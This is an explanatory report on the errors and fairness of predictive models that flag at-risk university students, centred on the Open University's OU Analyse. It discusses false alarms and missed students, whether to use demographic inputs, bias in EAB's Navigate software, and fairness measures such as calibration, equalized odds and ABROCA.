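The interviews cannot show how common each reason is. Only about one in twenty of the invited students took part, and they needed the time and willingness to talk. Students overwhelmed by work and children were probably less likely to reply. Hlosta, Papathoma and Herodotou (2020), in *Explaining Errors in Predictions of At-Risk Students in Distance Learning Education*, report that the first 12 interviewees were older than the students invited and had done better on earlier courses.

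The OU had followed up unexpected successes before. In *Succeeding Against the Odds*, Calvert (2017) selected 82 students on two modules who had passed in 2014 although the university had estimated their chance of passing at below 50%. This definition of unexpected success is much looser, since many students with an estimate of 45% will pass.

### The false alarms that fell on younger students

Among the 212 flagged OU students who were active in the last week, flags were wrong more often about younger students and, among them, about the better qualified. Of those under 37, 82% submitted, against 59% of the rest. Within the younger group, the share was 88% for students with A-levels or higher qualifications and 70% for the others. Most false alarms might be expected to fall on older students with jobs and few qualifications, because their lives differ most from those of conventional students.

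Hlosta and colleagues suggest that younger, better-qualified students find it easier to catch up at the last minute, while older and less qualified students may have too little free time. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that younger students are more likely to complete a module than older students who spend the same number of hours online. A 22-year-old with little online activity for two weeks may not have started yet, while a 50-year-old with a family and the same record may have run out of time to study.

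The result supports the claim that errors are unequal but changes the view of who bears them. If a university lowered older students' risk scores to protect them from being labelled, it might remove correct flags and leave some of these students without a call. But the evidence is thin. It covers only students who were active in the last week, and just 44 of them were 37 or over. The researchers also used a program that picks the dividing lines that best separate submitters from non-submitters, which tends to exaggerate differences. They did not break down the missed students by age.

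The conclusion of the four-step argument therefore follows logically. If two profiles with the same record have different risks, flagging both produces a larger share of false alarms in the lower-risk profile, and flagging neither produces a larger share of missed students in the higher-risk one. Over a whole module, however, a group may have too many flags at one level of activity and too few at another, and these errors may partly cancel out. Finding out which groups fare worse requires comparing actual errors, but Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) warn in *Beyond “Biased or Not”* that the usual measures of group bias in predictions about students are often unreliable.

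### Whether richer data or a better model would solve the problem

An engineer might accept all of this and reply that the system is unfinished. On this view, developers would reveal the hidden profiles by asking students how they study, adding the missing data, and using a more flexible model.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts. Bias, in the statistical sense, comes from a model that is too rigid to fit both groups, and a more flexible model reduces it. Variance comes from having too few records, and more records reduce it. Noise comes from whatever the recorded variables leave out, and only new variables reduce it. In the paper's tests on predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings, collecting more data was often a way to narrow the gap without making the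 model less accurate.

They also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can give the groups equal error rates unless it gets new information or departs from the best possible predictions. Suppose that even the best predictions from the available records are wrong for 10% of students who work days and 30% of those who work nights, because night shifts change at short notice. A university could equalise the rates by making the model less accurate for day workers, but this would not help night workers.

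A more complex model can also be confidently wrong more often than a simpler one. Galici and colleagues found this when they compared a neural network with a random forest on campus courses, although the two were often about equally accurate. They also doubted that a second model could catch the first one's mistakes, because it would need information the first did not have, and anyone with that information could use it to improve the first model directly.

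New data would help more, if students supply it. In the example of the 150 students, suppose the university asks everyone how they study, and the only replies come from 30 of the 60 who use downloads. The model gives those 30 a risk of 20% and does not flag them, so it misses six students it should have flagged. The other 120 have a pooled risk of 65%, so the model flags them all, which produces 42 false alarms. Total errors fall from 66 to 48, but the 30 download users who did not reply are worse off, because their predicted risk rises from 56% to 65%. Even if everyone replied, 30 errors would remain.

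The reasons that students gave in the OU interviews differ greatly in how easily a university could record them in time:

| Reason for the wrong prediction | What the OU could know two weeks before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Late or missing student loan | Whether the student has applied and the status of the application |
| Too many modules at once | Activity and submissions on the student's other modules |
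| Study from print, downloads or outside sources | The student's preference, if the university asks at the start |
| Prior knowledge | Earlier attempts at the module; other knowledge only through a test or a question |
| Sudden illness, family trouble or a broken computer | Often nothing, unless the student tells someone |

Hlosta and colleagues decided to add loan data to OU Analyse and test them on modules starting in 2020. These data could change the support offered as well as the prediction, since a student waiting for a loan needs financial advice rather than study help. The researchers also proposed a short questionnaire about print and online study, prior knowledge and digital skills. The existing records were also incomplete, since three interviewees had deadline extensions that did not appear in the data available to the system.

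Better records would not remove the errors that come from later events. Lundberg and colleagues studied this limit in a much harder task, predicting the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 pieces of information collected between birth and age nine. Hundreds of researchers had tried, and the best model explained only 19% of the variation. Lundberg's team then interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, "Charles", had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because that term he was attending online school from the basement and often played video games there. The interviews revealed no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

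A distance university predicts two weeks ahead instead of six years, so fewer events can intervene, and its predictions are far more accurate. But a parent can still fall ill in those two weeks. Hlosta and colleagues conclude that predictive models cannot account for computer problems or unexpected changes in family life, work or health. They also conclude that students who face these problems need good communication with tutors and advice from support services. They suggest that tutors ask students before the module starts how they plan to study, and watch for problems even when the system predicts with high confidence that a student will submit.

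## Whose past records the model learns from, and which personal details it should use

OU Analyse estimates the risks of this year's students from the records of last year's students on the same module. Three problems can affect these estimates. Historical bias occurs when the records are accurate but the outcomes in them reflect unequal treatment by the university. Representation bias occurs when the records include too few members of a group for the model to learn that group's pattern. Transfer failure occurs when a university uses a model on a different population, course design or year from the one that produced the training records.

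A university also has to decide which personal details to give the model. Including age, ethnicity, disability or postcode can make its predictions repeat past inequality, but the same amount of activity can imply different chances of success for students who differ in these details.

### Accurate records of unequal treatment

Suppose markers on a module have for years given Black students five marks fewer than White students for work of the same quality. The database records every mark correctly and covers thousands of Black students. A model trained on it predicts five marks fewer for the next Black student, and the prediction is correct as long as the marking stays the same. Baker and Hawn describe a similar model that takes five points off the predicted final grade of everyone in a group, and note that this makes it more accurate. An accuracy test can't detect the problem because it uses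 marks from the same markers.

Unequal treatment can also affect a student's records long before they enrol. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, give the example of American Advanced Placement courses, which many pupils in poorer districts cannot take because their schools do not offer them. A model that rewards good Advanced Placement grades therefore penalises these pupils for where they went to school. Similarly, an open university's database may record the same entry qualifications for a 45-year-old who left school at 16 to earn a wage as for someone who stayed on and failed.

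Black students at the Open University pass less often than White students, even when they spend the same number of hours online, but this does not show how much of the gap comes from marking, course materials, money or earlier schooling. A model can learn the gap whatever its cause, so establishing historical bias requires evidence from outside the training data, such as having the work marked again by people who do not know who wrote it.

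### Too few records of a group

Baker and Hawn cite a study by Anderson and colleagues that predicted graduation at one American university. The data covered more than 14,000 students, but only 44 were Indigenous, and the models' performance for those 44 was very unstable. Error is also hard to measure in such a small group. If a model is wrong for 22 of 44 students, the true error rate for similar students could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

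The researchers already had records for every undergraduate at the university, so better sampling could not have helped. Baker and Hawn suggest combining records from several universities, or deliberately collecting more records from small groups. Eynon adds in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education* that a model may still work better for the majority even when the data include a minority in its correct proportion. Most training procedures reduce the total error, and a slight improvement for 14,000 students usually reduces it more than a large improvement for 44.

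Mature and part-time students are a minority on most campuses, so a campus model may have few examples of them. At the OU they are the majority, and local data describe them well. Other groups there are small, such as students in prisons and other secure places, who make up a little over 1% of the total. If they were spread evenly across modules, the model for a module with 1,500 students would have about 19 of them to learn from. The university could get more records by combining several modules, but it would risk grouping together learners who differ in important ways.

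Adding records does not remove every bias. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) tested models that predict college success, using American data. The models underestimated Black and Hispanic students' chances of success, according to the American Educational Research Association's press release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024). Adding more examples of successful students from different backgrounds was not enough to remove the bias, Education Week (2024) reported. One reason was that the models gave weight to admission test scores, which more records of the same kind would still contain. These scores are closely linked to race and can be a less accurate guide to whether Black students will earn a degree.

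### Models trained on other students

A distance university that buys a prediction system may get a model trained mostly on data from campus students. Online and campus students can differ greatly even within one institution. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) describes a large American public university that offers many degrees both on campus and fully online. Its online students averaged 27 years old, compared with 20 on campus. About 77% of online students studied part time, compared with 13% on campus, and 41% did not return after a year, compared with 17% on campus.

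The difference in dropout rates alone would make a model trained on one group estimate risk wrongly for the other. Suppose that students who dropped out had the same kinds of records in both groups, as did students who stayed, and only the dropout rate differed. An online student to whom the campus model gave a 30% risk would have a real risk of about 59%. If the university flagged everyone the model put above 50%, it would flag only online students whose real risk was above 77% and miss many others at risk. The model might still rank students in the right order, so a test of ranking would not reveal the error.

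Student records also differ between campuses and open universities. On a campus where nearly everyone studies full time, a light course load may be a sign that a student is struggling, but at an open university it is normal.

Earlier studies of transfer had mixed results. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, describe a trial by Jayaprakash and colleagues, who trained an early-alert model at one liberal arts college and used it at four others. The model caught 85% of at-risk students at the original college and between 61% and 84% at the others. Li and colleagues moved models of academic achievement from the United States to other countries, and the models performed significantly worse in less developed ones.

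Gardner and colleagues ran a larger test at four American public universities. They predicted which first-time, first-year students on bachelor's degrees would fail to return the following autumn. The share who left ranged from 2% at one university to 43% at another. Privacy rules made it hard to share student data, so the universities exchanged only trained models, and the team spent a year converting their records to a common format. The researchers then compared each university's own model with three alternatives:

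- a single model from another university;
- the average of the predictions from the other three universities' models;
- a new model that combined local data with the predictions of all the universities' models.

At two universities, each outside model on its own ranked students about as well as the local model, while at the other two the results depended on where the model came from. The average of three outside models showed no detectable difference in ranking from the local model at any of the four universities. Adding local data to the outside predictions brought no further gain. A small institution, or one with no past records, could therefore do well by averaging several outside models instead of choosing one.

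The researchers also measured ranking separately for men and women who belonged to under-represented minorities and for men and women who did not. Borrowed models did not widen the largest gap between these four groups, although most models, local or borrowed, had a gap.

The results are encouraging for campus universities but support only a cautious conclusion for open ones. None of the four was an open university, and the data left out students who had transferred from elsewhere or were returning to study. Gardner and colleagues also scored the models only on how well they ranked students by risk. A university with 43% dropout that averaged models from places with much lower rates could rank its students well and still greatly underestimate their risk. It would need to recalibrate the estimates on its own students before setting a threshold.

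A local model can fail in the same way from one year to the next. If a module team replaces an online quiz with a printed workbook, clicks fall for everyone, and last year's model may flag students who are keeping up. The intake can also change. As new OU undergraduates get younger, a model that ignores age would tend to overstate their risk, because younger students are more likely to complete than older students who spend the same hours online. Training a product on OULAD would also be a problem, because failure and withdrawal were much more common in that dataset than on OU modules in recent years.

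### Why a university might leave personal details out

If a 52-year-old student's age adds ten percentage points to her predicted risk, those points stay there all year, whatever she does. Many people think it unfair to flag a student for something she cannot change. An article on the UK higher education site Wonkhe makes the practical argument that a system that predicts poor results from a student's postcode mostly repeats what the university already knows, and that a student who wants to do better needs advice about things she can change.

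Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, similarly recommend that schools and colleges predicting which students are at risk collect personal details and use them to check whether a model works equally well for each group, but not to make the predictions. They argue that using these details as inputs may reinforce existing bias and makes predictions harder to act on. They also object that the categories are crude. For example, OULAD's single yes-or-no entry for disability does not distinguish dyslexia from a progressive illness.

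It is not always clear whether a personal detail can change. Baker and colleagues compare a pupil's home language, which a school cannot alter, with the label "English language learner", which it tries to remove by teaching English. A continuous measure of fluency would reflect progress better than either. Disability is also difficult to use, because a distance university's record of it depends on the student's decision to disclose it. If students believed that disclosure would raise their risk score, some might not disclose and would lose the adjustments they need.

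Some predictive models use students' demographic data and others do not. Baker and colleagues report that the American school software PowerSchool uses it, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus do not. In a review they cite of educational data mining papers, about half of the papers that analysed demographics used them to make predictions.

### Why removing them may not help

If a university deletes ethnicity from the model, the remaining inputs may still carry much of the same information. Education Next (2021) notes that term grades and credits earned, the strongest predictors of completing college, are correlated with group membership because of longstanding inequalities in education. A university can hardly leave grades out of the model. Baker and Hawn suggest discarding an input that mainly stands in for a group, or keeping only the part that group membership does not explain, though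 such corrections need testing.

The other argument for using personal details is that the same behaviour can imply different risks for different students, as Nguyen and colleagues found for OU students of different ages. Suppose the university contacts anyone whose chance of completing a module is below 65%. A model given only hours online might estimate a chance of about 70% for both a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old, and flag neither. If also given their ages, it might lower the 60-year-old's chance to about 60% and flag that student, who may welcome the call.

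In this case age probably stands in for something else, such as free time, health or confidence with computers. A university could ask students about these directly. The answers would describe the individual student, and some could change during the year, which would partly answer the objection to flagging people for their age. But many students would not answer, whereas the university already has their ages on file.

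The evidence that personal details improve accuracy is mixed. In a 2013 study of OU data, Wolff and colleagues found that adding a demographic variable improved predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that models of American college grades performed substantially better with race than without it. Baker and colleagues contrast this result with a study by Yu and others, in which demographic inputs made grade predictions substantially worse, and one by Deho and colleagues, which found no benefit. Baker and colleagues suggest that the findings differ partly because Kleinberg's team used far fewer other variables than Yu's.

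### The same predictions with and without four details

The 2021 study by Yu and colleagues is especially relevant to distance learning because it tested online and campus students separately. The researchers used records of 24,198 online and 93,457 campus students to predict, at the end of the first term, who would not return the following autumn. They trained the models on earlier intakes and tested them on students who started in autumn 2018.

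One version used 58 inputs, including grades, course load and earlier qualifications. The other left out four of them: gender, whether the student belonged to an under-represented minority (here anyone neither White nor Asian), whether they were in the first generation of their family to attend college, and high financial need. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, the technique Hlosta and colleagues describe for OU Analyse.

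| | Online, with the four details | Online, without | Campus, with | Campus, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions that were right | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Leavers whom the model flagged | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Returning students whom it did not flag | 82.4% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The four details helped the model find about six more of the roughly 3,000 online leavers in the test. Gaps in error rates between groups hardly changed. Both versions treated some groups unequally, so leaving the details out did not make the model fair.

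The researchers checked whether the other inputs had replaced the missing ones, and found this plausible only for gender. The other inputs were poor predictors of minority status, family education and financial need. A simpler explanation is that the four details were weak predictors of dropout, since on their own they explained almost none of the variation in who left. This weakens the argument about proxies at this university, though a university with larger gaps between its groups might get a different result.

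Adding the personal details did change the order of students on the risk list. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, women moved up by an average of 50 places and men moved down by 88, although men were more likely to leave (49.5% against 40.7%). Students with high financial need moved down by 60 places, although they left more often than better-off students. Yu and colleagues regard this as a small gain in fairness, because groups with worse outcomes received slightly lower risk scores, and they recommend keeping the details. But if advisers ring students from the top of the list, some men and poorer students will wait longer.

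The study does not answer the most important question for an open university, which is whether it could remove details such as age without making its predictions less accurate. Both versions of the model used age and part-time status, and the researchers did not test disability or postcode.

### Race in American advising software

In March 2021 the news organisation The Markup published Feathers's investigation of Navigate, an advising system from the company EAB that more than 500 American universities and colleges used. The system labels students as having a low, moderate or high risk of leaving if they stay in their chosen subject. Feathers obtained documents and student risk data from public universities. At four large ones, the software labelled Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. Nearly all the universities examined used race as an input, and several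 listed it as a "high impact predictor".

EAB trained each university's model on two to ten or more years of that university's own records. This reduces the risk that a model fails because it was trained on students from elsewhere, but each model still learned from its university's past treatment of students, including any bias in that treatment.

A higher rate of high-risk labels does not show that more of the labels were wrong. If Black students at these universities had left twice as often, an accurate model would also have flagged more of them. The way staff saw the scores was a stronger reason for concern. According to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), advisers rarely received an explanation of how the system calculated them. A feature called Major Explorer showed how a student's risk might fall in a different, "less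 risky" subject. Experts told The Markup that this was likely to push Black students out of science, mathematics and engineering.

EAB replied that each university chose its own variables, and that it offered race as an option to expose disparities and prompt action. But administrators at several universities, including Texas A&M University, did not know that their model used race.

By the end of March 2021, Texas A&M had responded by saying it would stop showing the risk scores to advisers, and had asked EAB for new models that did not use race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst seemed to have hidden the scores from some users, but one professor could still see them. The University of Houston had changed nothing, and four other universities had not answered. EAB said it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its clients.

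Iris Palmer, an adviser at the think tank New America who has written a guide to such systems, doubted that removing race would solve the problem. A model can infer race from combinations of postcode, school and family income. She thought it more useful to train staff and show them which factors had produced each student's score.

### "Attributes" and "behaviours" at one university

Another American university had already removed demographic details from its model. For *We called that a behavior*, Whitman (2020) spent 12 months among the staff who built the model and interviewed 30 of them. The university, which had about 30,000 undergraduates, wanted to predict who would graduate within four years. Staff found at first that race, gender, family income and high school were among the strongest predictors. One administrator said the correlations implied that a student should "Be more white.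 Be more male. Be wealthier."

Nobody could give students that advice, so staff divided the data into two groups. "Attributes" were details that students could not change, and the model did not use them. "Behaviours" were details that staff thought students could control. The same administrator counted the number of credits a student took and where the student lived as behaviours, although both can depend on money.

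The main measure of behaviour came from campus WiFi logs, which the university had collected to maintain its network. Staff now used them as a proxy for attending class and spending time on campus. Whitman kept a diary of time on campus and compared it with the log, which had missing hours and wrong locations. Staff knew about such gaps, and one data scientist said the team had to assume they were random. They may not be random, because a student without a working phone or laptop does not appear in the logs. Staff treated the measure as a record of students' choices, but it could partly reflect what students could afford.

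The university used the results to advise students, for example, to attend class and spend more time on campus. Whitman argues that this made graduation look like a matter of personal choice and hid the obstacles that some students faced. Some of the university's data scientists warned that spending more time on campus would make little difference to a student's predicted result within a term.

The same objection applies to clicks and study loads at a distance university. If the university removes a night-shift nurse's age and job from the model but keeps her clicks, her circumstances still affect her score, but her tutor sees only low activity.

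Supporters of leaving race out of predictive models can cite Georgia State University. Perrotta reports in *Colour-blind learning analytics improve the success of marginalised groups* that the graduation rate of Black students there rose from 48% in 2011 to 55% in 2018, after the university introduced predictive modelling. Perrotta accepts that the students benefited, but argues that such models promote the idea that success depends on individual effort and draw attention away from wider inequality. The comparison over time also can't separate the effect of leaving out race from the effect of the advice students received.

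### Whether the score brings help or closes a door

Much of the dispute depends on how institutions use the predictions. The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, wrote in *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) that the racial gap in Navigate's scores might matter less if the scores only brought students more support. The gap matters more if the scores steer students away from a subject.

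When institutions use a risk score to allocate help, the group that the model flags too rarely is likely to lose most. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023) studied community colleges and found that bias in its models could give at-risk Black students less support than White students at lower risk. In such cases, there is good reason to test whether using ethnicity or age would help the model find the students it misses.

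When a university uses risk scores to restrict students' choices, the group that the model flags too often loses most. An adviser might use a 60% risk of failure to talk a student out of physics, or to stop a distance student from registering for a full-time load. The forecast may be accurate because earlier students like her failed after poor teaching or with too little money. Turning her away because of it would penalise her for how the university treated them. The argument for excluding personal details is strongest here, but that would not be enough, since her grades and school history may still reflect the same inequality.

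A university deciding which details to use must therefore also decide what staff may do with the score. An adviser who opened Navigate to find out who needed support could also see, on the same screen, which easier subject to suggest.

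## How unequal error is measured

Take two groups of 1,000 students. In group A 300 students fail, and in group B 500 do. In both groups the model flags 70% of the students who fail, and 70% of its flags are right. Once the results are in, the counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 210 | 350 |
| Missed students | 90 | 150 |
| False alarms | 90 | 150 |
| Correct non-flags | 610 | 350 |

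In both groups, the model flags the same share of students who go on to fail, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. But it wrongly flags 90 of the 700 successful students in group A (12.9%) and 150 of the 500 in group B (30%). Whether the model is fair to group B therefore depends on which rates the university compares.

In the formulas below, Y = 1 if a student fails and 0 if the student succeeds. F = 1 if the model flags the student and 0 if it does not. P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) is the share of successful students in group A whom the model flags.

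### Rates of flags and errors

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal flag rates: P(F = 1 | A) = P(F = 1 | B). The model in the example fails this test because it flags 30% of group A and 50% of group B. The measure does not depend on which students actually fail. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) object to it in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, giving the example of some online data science courses where women drop out more often than men. A model with equal flag rates could not predict this difference, even though the prediction would be correct and support staff would need it.

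Other measures compare mistakes among students with the same result. Equal miss rates require P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, B), and equal false-alarm rates require P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, B). A model that meets both conditions satisfies equalized odds. Equal opportunity is looser and requires only one of them, here equal miss rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed both standards in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that equalized odds, unlike statistical parity, allows a perfect forecast when base rates differ. The example satisfies equal opportunity, with a miss rate of 30% in each group, but not equalized odds.

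Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in both groups: P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, B). The example meets this requirement, with 70% of flags correct in each group. On its own, predictive parity guarantees little. Kizilcec and Lee imagine a course that 25% of men and 50% of women drop out of. A model could flag every man, so that 25% of the flags on men are correct, and only a few women, chosen so that 25% of their flags are also correct. This model meets predictive parity, but all the men get extra help and most of the women who need it do not.

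### Calibration and comparisons between individuals

Calibration within groups applies to the risk score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. For a score R, it requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, B) = r for every value r, so that 60% of the students with a 60% score fail in each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) argues that without calibration, people who use the scores would have a reason to treat the same score differently in different groups. Staff would have such a reason if, for example, a score of 60% meant a risk of 50% in one group and 70% in the other.

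Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still produce flags that are more reliable for one group than for another. With a threshold of 50%, the flagged students in one group might all have scores near 55% and those in the other near 85%. A useless model can also be calibrated. If the university gave every student a score equal to their group's actual rate, say 30% in group A and 50% in group B, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for both groups. A threshold of 40% would then flag everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

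Kizilcec and Lee also describe measures that compare individuals. Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar students, so somebody has to define "similar". A definition based on clicks would count a nurse who studies from downloaded materials as similar to a student who has given up. Counterfactual fairness requires that a student's prediction would be the same if the student belonged to another group. Testing this requires a causal model, for example of how a disability affects study, which is hard to verify from records alone.

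### The ROC curve and ABROCA

A university may use one threshold for a reminder email and another for a long call from an adviser. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a model performs at every threshold. At a threshold of 100% the model flags nobody, so it catches no failing students and raises no false alarms. As the threshold falls, it catches more failing students but also flags more successful ones, until it flags everybody at 0%. The curve plots the share of failing students caught (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good model's curve rises steeply at the left.

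The area under the curve (AUC) is the measure of ranking on which OU Analyse scored 0.89. Comparing two groups' AUCs can miss unequal error because the curves may cross. Suppose group A's curve is 0.04 higher on average over the left half of the graph, and group B's is 0.04 higher over the right half. The two AUCs are equal, although the model works better for group A at high thresholds and for group B at low ones.

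Gardner, Brooks and Baker designed the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA, to detect such differences. If a(x) and b(x) are the heights of the two curves at false-alarm rate x, then

ABROCA = ∫ |a(x) − b(x)| dx, from x = 0 to x = 1.

The absolute value stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling, so ABROCA in this example is 0.04. Identical curves give an ABROCA of 0. Gardner and colleagues compared how five dropout models performed for men and women on 44 MOOCs, and the models' average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035.

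Like other tests of ranking, ABROCA cannot detect risk estimates that are too high or too low for a whole group. If a model added 20 percentage points to every score in group B, ABROCA would not change, but many more of its students would be above the threshold. A low ABROCA therefore does not replace checking calibration and the error rates at the thresholds staff use.

The name "ABROCA" also has more than one meaning. *Fairness in Learning Analytics*, by Riazy, Simbeck and Schreck, uses it for one group's AUC minus the other's, the comparison that Gardner and colleagues wanted to replace.

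### What "positive" means

Most papers report errors as false positives and false negatives, whose meanings depend on which outcome the researchers call "positive". Gardner and colleagues call dropping out positive, while Riazy and colleagues call passing positive. Inside Higher Ed, writing about campus models, uses "false negative" for a false alarm, in which a model predicts that a student will fail but the student goes on to graduate.

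| Term in the paper | If "positive" means "will fail" | If "positive" means "will pass" |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | False alarm | Missed student |
| False negative | Missed student | False alarm |
| Low true positive rate | Many missed students | Many false alarms |
| Equal opportunity | Equal miss rates | Equal false-alarm rates |

Misreading which outcome counts as "positive" can reverse a finding. For students aged 25 to 35 at the Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied, the original model had a true positive rate of 95.3%. "Positive" meant "predicted successful", so the model correctly left 95.3% of successful students unflagged. It missed 54.3% of those who did not succeed. A reader who took "positive" to mean "at risk" would wrongly conclude that the model caught nearly every struggling student.

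The choice between comparing flags and comparing predicted passes also affects tests based on ratios. Under the 80% rule, an American guideline on discrimination in employment, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Riazy and colleagues apply the rule to predicted passes. If a model flags 10% of one group and 15% of another, the ratio of flag rates is 0.67, which breaks the rule, but the ratio of predicted pass rates is 85 to 90, or 0.94, which satisfies it. AUC and ABROCA avoid the problem because swapping the two classes does not change either value.

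### Why the measures conflict

The unequal false-alarm rates in the opening example follow from the other numbers. Let p be a group's base rate, m its miss rate and v the reliability of its flags. Out of N students, pN fail, and the model correctly flags pN(1 − m) of them. If a share v of all flags is right, there are (1 − v)/v false alarms for every correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the N(1 − p) students who succeed gives the formula that Chouldechova uses:

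false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In the example, v is 0.7 and m is 0.3 in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.3. The first factor is 3/7 in group A and 1 in group B, which gives false-alarm rates of 12.9% and 30%. If two groups have different base rates and equally reliable flags, their miss rates and false-alarm rates cannot both be equal unless the model raises no false alarms.

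Suppose the university requires a false-alarm rate of 12.9% in group B and still wants 70% of flags to be right. The formula then gives a miss rate of 70%. Fewer of the group's successful students would be wrongly flagged, but the model would miss 350 of the 500 failing students instead of 150, so more students who needed help would be overlooked.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that the high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates.

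Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that students who fail have the same average score in both groups, and that students who succeed also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If failing students average f and successful students average s, then p = pf + (1 − p)s, so s = p(1 − f)/(1 − p). If failing students average 60% in both groups of the example, successful students must average 17% in group A and 40% in group B.

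Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to people who assign risk scores by judgement, so replacing the model with experienced tutors would not remove the conflict.

Open University pass rates for Black and White students differ by 11.4 percentage points, so a model can treat the two groups equally on some measures of error and unequally on others. For example, if 30% of White students and 41.4% of Black students did not pass, a model might flag 70% of those students in each group, and 70% of its flags in each group might be correct. It would then wrongly flag 12.9% of the White students who passed and about 21% of the Black students who passed.

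### Phone calls and easier modules

A university usually cannot satisfy every measure, so it has to decide which errors do the most harm. That depends on what happens to students who are flagged. Kizilcec and Lee contrast putting students on academic probation with assigning them a personal tutor. Chouldechova limits her analysis of harm to cases where a high-risk label leads to a penalty, because some agencies use such labels to offer help.

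If a flag brings only a friendly phone call, failing students the model misses lose more than students it flags by mistake, so equal miss rates matter most. The model in the example does reasonably well, since it finds 70% of the failing students in each group. False alarms matter more when advisers are short of time.

If a flag leads an adviser to steer the student to an easier module, the same model looks much worse. Riazy and colleagues warn that students may lose the chance to do well if staff move them to a lower-level learning environment because of a poor prediction. In the example, this would happen to 30% of the capable students in group B and 12.9% of those in group A.

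When every flagged student bears the same penalty, Chouldechova shows that such harm can be measured by multiplying the penalty by the difference in flag rates. If steering makes a capable student miss 30 credits of more demanding study, capable students lose an average of 9 credits in group B and 3.9 in group A, a difference of 5.1. For this use, equal false-alarm rates matter more than equal miss rates.

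The same model may be used for both phone calls and course advice, and staff may add new uses after the university has checked it. A university that approves a model because its miss rates are equal should therefore record that the approval covers phone calls and not course advice. Even a flag meant only to prompt support can do harm if it lowers a tutor's expectations. Kizilcec and Lee cite the Pygmalion effect, in which teachers who expect less of students act in ways that reduce those students' performance.

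### Small groups

McConvey and colleagues' test data included 42 students of "unknown gender", a category that combined non-binary students, people who had declined to answer and people whose data were missing. Of the 24 who did not succeed, the original model missed three, or 12.5%. After the researchers recalibrated the model's scores, it missed seven, or 29.2%. A difference of four students more than doubled the miss rate, and even the second figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

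ABROCA can also easily lead a researcher with a small sample to report bias where there is none, because it can never be negative and chance differences between two curves can only add to it. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that worked equally well for two groups of the same size, with an AUC of 0.8 in each. With 100 students in the test data, the median ABROCA was 0.08, and almost no values fell below 0.03. With 500 students the median was 0.04, and with 1,000 it was 0.03.

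One remedy is to compare the measured value with what chance would produce. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes shuffling the group labels among the students many times and recalculating ABROCA after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the measured value, chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

This test prevents many false findings of bias but often fails to detect real bias. In simulations with 1,000 test students in equal groups, it had the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs were at least 0.1 apart. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 students were too few. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 was low even with 2,000 students. Assignment data can be about this unbalanced, since 89% of the students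 in Hlosta and colleagues' confident predictions submitted their assignments. A report of "no significant bias" from one module may therefore mean only that the module had too few students for the test to detect bias. Publishing the number of students and the margin of error for each group would let readers judge whether this was the case.

### Combinations of traits

A university may check age and disability separately and miss a problem that affects older disabled students. Suppose that each of four groups contains 100 students who fail, and that the model misses these numbers of them:

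| | Not disabled | Disabled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Older | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| All | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The miss rate is 30% for both younger and older students, and 30% for students with and without a disability. Comparing students by age or by disability alone shows no difference, yet the model misses older disabled students twice as often as younger disabled students.

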